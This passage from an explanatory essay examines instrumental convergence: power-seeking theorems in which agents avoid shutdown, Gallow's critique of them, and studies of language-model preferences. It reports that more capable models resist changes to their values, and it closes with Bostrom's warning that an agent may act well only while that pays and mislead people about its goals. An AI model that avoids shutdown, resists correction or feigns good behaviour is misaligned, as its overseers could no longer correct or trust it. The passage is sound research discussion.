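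- Better technology. This is worth developing only if its benefits exceed the costs.
- Resources. With advanced technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count again. An agent whose rivals already control the available resources may have little reason to pursue them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. But the agent still has the goal when it chooses to abandon it. If Ada wants sand counted next year and today takes a pill that will make her indifferent to sand, she can expect less sand to be counted. Whether taking the pill is irrational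 depends on whether she should judge today's choice by its effects on what she wants today. Under standard expected-utility theory, she should judge it that way.

### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the argument about shared means. Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left one leads to permanent shutdown, and the right one leads to a hall, from which the robot can go to a workshop or a garden and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and its goal gives shutdown, the workshop and the garden the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Going right is best in four of the six possible orders.

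The proof relies on symmetry. For any goal that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the values of shutdown and the workshop gives a goal that makes going right best. Each goal that favours the left door therefore has a counterpart that favours the right one. The garden adds further goals that favour the right door, so most goals favour it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result an agent can reach from it, averaged over many goals. If each place has a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 2/3, because an agent in the hall can choose the better of two places. The difference grows with the number of options. If the right door led to 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a hundred. By the same reasoning, most goals give a far-sighted Pac-Man player a reason to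 avoid the ghosts, though most of those goals have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

This result holds only if the robot is patient. If it cares only about its next step, it compares shutdown with the hall, and each is equally likely to be better. The theorem also covers only perfectly optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe, and it counts every rearrangement of the values equally, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and shows a similar tendency in a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the agent's goal.

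### How weak is the general tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between something being useful to have and being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To predict whether a superintelligent agent will pursue resources, we need to know whether the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks for that agent, and the drawbacks depend on what it wants.

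Gallow imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. She assigns some value to every way the world could turn out. Before we learn her desires, we expect each outcome to have the same value to her, and learning the value of one gives us no information about the others. Gallow then fixes what Sia believes about her options and asks which she will probably choose.

In a one-off decision, any option is as likely to be better than another as to be worse, so no option can have more than an even chance of being the best. But Gallow does find a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has one option with a certain outcome and two that are each a coin flip between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, the certain option has a 37% chance of being the best, and each gamble has a 32% chance. A gamble is less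 likely to be the best because it averages a good outcome with a worse one.

When decisions have several stages, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping present desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. The second agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. But he finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. For example, if Sia is highly disruptive, ending her life may leave less to chance than preserving it. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

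Sia also differs from Turner and colleagues' robot because she can care about how she reaches an outcome, while the robot's goal gives values only to places. If she most wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to interrupt her work to collect resources, even if they would let her calculate faster later.

Gallow's model probably understates how useful resources are for the goals that people usually worry about. In his model, two worlds that differ by a single atom can have unrelated values. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, or as many digits of π, values similar worlds similarly, and more energy and matter nearly always help with such goals. The case for shared means is therefore strong for open-ended goals about quantities but weak for desires in general. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument also needs an account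 of what it takes for an act to promote a goal, and finds that neither of the two existing accounts it examines supports the dangerous form of convergence.

### How much of a world model must agents share?

Turner and colleagues vary the goal but give every agent in their theorem the same correct model of the environment. Suppose a second robot wrongly believes that shutdown leads to an afterlife with 50 places to choose from. Including the workshop and the garden, it believes there are 52 places, and for 96% of goals the best one is in the afterlife. Both robots keep their options open, but for most goals the first avoids shutdown and the second chooses it. Agents will pursue the same means only if they agree well enough about what those means do.

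They don't need the same concepts, however. In the earlier example of two robots in a house, one tracks rooms and the other tracks brightness. Both run on batteries, and there is only one charging socket. The first robot's model might predict that it can visit more rooms after being in a certain corner. The second's might predict that it can keep changing the light after following a certain pattern of brightness. Both robots will then go to the socket and get in each other's way, though neither has a concept of electricity or shares the other's concepts. Each only needs to model accurately how some of its actions affect its ability to keep acting.

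Competition for matter and energy doesn't require beliefs at all. Trees compete for sunlight because natural selection has fitted them to places where light is scarce. But natural selection works slowly and only in conditions that keep recurring. To find new sources of energy in unfamiliar conditions, an agent has to predict what its actions will do there.

Knowledge also affects which resources agents compete for. No eighteenth-century government would have fought a war over uranium, because nobody knew how to get energy from it. Two agents with different theories of physics might each ignore the resources the other values most. Bostrom expects this to matter less with mature technology, since almost any matter or energy would then be useful to almost any agent. But to develop that technology, agents would have to learn a great deal about the same physical world.

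Planning agents could pursue the same instrumental goals while using different concepts for much of the world, but they would still need some shared beliefs. Two robots that use the same socket need only a small overlap in beliefs, and the overlap needed grows with the range of situations in which agents succeed. By a theorem of Richens and colleagues, agents that succeed at enough goals that take many steps must make similar predictions. Shared instrumental goals can also increase the overlap, because agents that want the same energy have reason to track the same sources of it.

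### Do language models want the same things?

Language models let researchers compare the preferences of many systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

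Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / sqrt(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Models with higher scores on a standard exam benchmark also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data are the likely cause.

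If capability alone pushed agents towards Bostrom's shared means, more capable models should place more value on power and on keeping their present goals. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their values, but the results for power did not fit the prediction. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AI non-coercive power, but this did not change with capability, and more capable models disliked coercive power more. Developers' safety training may have hidden other trends that fit the prediction.

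All these preferences came from answers to hypothetical questions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. The models agreed substantially about which kinds of question to answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments. The correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries, and it was near zero or slightly negative for several pairs of models. Models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. This could mean that preferences converge as models improve, or that weak and strong models have different preferences.

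The wording of a question can have a large effect on a model's answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that changing the prompt can switch each of the preferences it measures on or off. Swapping the order of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of moral dilemmas with four versions of the prompt and observed effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. It concludes that no version is neutral.

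Other measurements vary less with wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five wordings of each task. Scores on a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% of their average between wordings, but decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. American and Chinese models had similar values, and a check suggested that the similarity was not just a result of testing in English.

Even a stable preference may not guide what a model does. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and others in which models' stated values were almost identical but their behaviour often departed from them. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by offering them outcomes they preferred and found no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test the link between measured preferences and behaviour instead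 of assuming it.

There is good evidence that current language models share many preferences, and weaker evidence that more capable models have more similar preferences. Neither finding is strong evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Companies train these models on much of the same text and then train them to be similar assistants, so we would expect similar preferences even if intelligence had no effect on goals. Mazeika and colleagues also shifted a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which suggests that its knowledge did not fix its preferences. A better test would train models to the same level of ability on the same data but reward them for opposed goals.

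### Why opposed interests impede agreement

Different goals can keep agents' beliefs from converging even when the agents have a common prior. The agreement theorems assume that people report their credences honestly, and people with opposed interests often have a reason not to.

Suppose Ada is selling a car and knows whether it is sound. Ben's credence that it is sound is 1/2, and he will buy it only if his credence reaches 0.6. Ada wants the money and doesn't care what happens to Ben. If Ben would take her word, she will say the car is sound whether it is or not. He is equally likely to hear this either way, so by Bayes' theorem his credence stays at 1/2. Ada's credence is 0 or 1, and nothing she says can bring his closer to it. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because her credence never becomes common knowledge.

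Ben can learn from what sellers say if some of them are honest. If half of all sellers tell the truth regardless of their interests, he will hear "sound" from every seller with a sound car and from half of those with a bad one. His credence then rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, and he buys. An honest seller can't raise it further by talking, but she could let a mechanic inspect the car. Penalties for lying can also make a report believable. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals could make keeping their commitments a final goal and let others verify the change.

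Convergence on means can make the problem worse. If the socket can charge only one of the two robots, each gains if the other believes the socket is broken. Wanting the same thing gives them opposed interests and a reason to mislead each other. They can still come to agree about anything both can check for themselves.

An agent's final goals are among the hardest things for others to check. Bostrom warns that an agent might behave well only because it benefits from doing so, and stop when its circumstances change. Until then, it may act exactly like an agent that values good behaviour for its own sake, so even a long record of cooperation would be little evidence of which kind of agent it is. Asking the agent is no more reliable if it gains by telling people what they want to hear.
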